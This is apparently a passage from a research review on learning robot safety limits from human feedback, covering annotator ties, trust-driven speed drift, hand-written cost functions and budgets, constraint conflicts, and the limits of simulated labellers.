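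Forcing people to choose can make a model look more accurate than it is. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out that instructions to annotators typically exclude ties, which has probably biased the data towards the Bradley-Terry model. Cao and colleagues also asked their volunteers to avoid ties. A user with a limit who declines to choose could mean that both handovers are fine or that both are unacceptable, so an interface should offer these as separate answers.

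Zhu and colleagues expect supervisors to intervene later as they come to trust a robot, on top of any delay in their reactions. They simulated this in their experiments by raising the error that supervisors were supposed to tolerate as the policy improved.

In a home, this could become a cycle. The arm moves at 0.25 m/s for a month without touching anyone, so the user stops objecting at 0.28 m/s, the robot learns that this speed is acceptable, and another uneventful month follows. Some of this is reasonable, because experience with a safe robot should make people less nervous. But a month without a collision is weak evidence about the risk of rare collisions, and a user who has stopped paying attention has not consented to a higher speed. An outer limit that feedback can tighten but not loosen would stop the upward drift in speed.

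### What a hand-written constraint assumes

Writing the limit as a constraint avoids most of these assumptions, but it assumes that someone can write the cost function, choose the budget and foresee conflicts with other limits.

Writing the cost involves choosing the right quantities and combining them correctly. Cao and colleagues asked GPT-5 to write a reward for making a simulated two-legged robot walk. GPT-5 correctly chose forward speed, upright posture and height, but it added them where the benchmark multiplies posture by speed. A robot that stood still at the right height could therefore earn half the maximum reward.

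A cost can go wrong in the same way. The cup limit applies only when the hand is both too fast and too near. Suppose an engineer instead added half a point at each step for each condition met. The slow policy, which spends 40 steps of its last metre near the person, would have a cost of 20. The fast policy, which is both too fast and too near for 20 steps, would also have a cost of 20, so no limit on the cost could allow the policy the user wants and rule out the one they object to.

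Choosing the budget requires a number that few users have considered. In the experiments described earlier, budgets came from benchmark conventions, the engineers' judgement or, in SafeVLA, a percentage of the cost an unconstrained robot had incurred. Zhu and colleagues note that people are often inaccurate when asked for numerical values directly. An engineer can make the question easier by converting the budget into everyday terms. For example, a budget of two steps per handover, at ten cups a day, means two seconds a day above the speed limit. A user may well reply that they want none, which sets the budget to zero and avoids most of the difficulties with averages.

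Conflicts become harder to foresee as the number of limits grows. The eleven constraints that Kim and colleagues used for walking robots form 55 pairs, and the more than 60 limits on Solo-12 form at least 1,770. Three limits can also conflict even when any two of them are compatible, so checking pairs is not enough. The engineer can look for conflicts in simulation before the robot arrives, but only in situations the simulator includes.

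These assumptions are at least written down, so a user who learns that the budget is 2 can object to it. An assumption about the user's rationality parameter is harder to object to because it is hidden in a training formula.

### Labellers that satisfy every premise

Zhu and colleagues observe that most research on learning robot behaviour from preferences uses a simulated labeller because human labellers are expensive. Real people often appear only in a small demonstration, such as teaching a robot to lift its left leg.

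A typical simulated labeller has a fixed limit, reads the simulator's exact state, adds up the reward that the algorithm is trying to recover, and never gets tired or learns to trust the robot. It meets nearly every premise in the list by design, so good results with it show that an algorithm works if the premises hold. Some researchers add random errors, which tests the fourth premise in part. Systematic errors, circular preferences and answers that change with the question's wording remain largely untested. Zhu and colleagues cite work arguing that a noiseless labeller can make the true preferences harder to learn, because inconsistent answers carry information about how close two options are.

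Besides costing less, simulated labellers let researchers measure how far the learned reward is from the true one, because the researchers know the true reward. Nobody knows a real user's limit. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people a known reward, and with this approach researchers can study real judgement against a known answer. But it cannot show whether people have a stable limit of their own.

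After training, researchers could ask the same users to judge new runs of the finished policy without telling them which runs the model considers safe. The share of runs they reject would measure the whole process, from the users' first answers to the policy's final behaviour. The test would have to include a real robot within reach of the person. Gong and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues learned from real people's judgements of safety, but those people were watching simulated cars.
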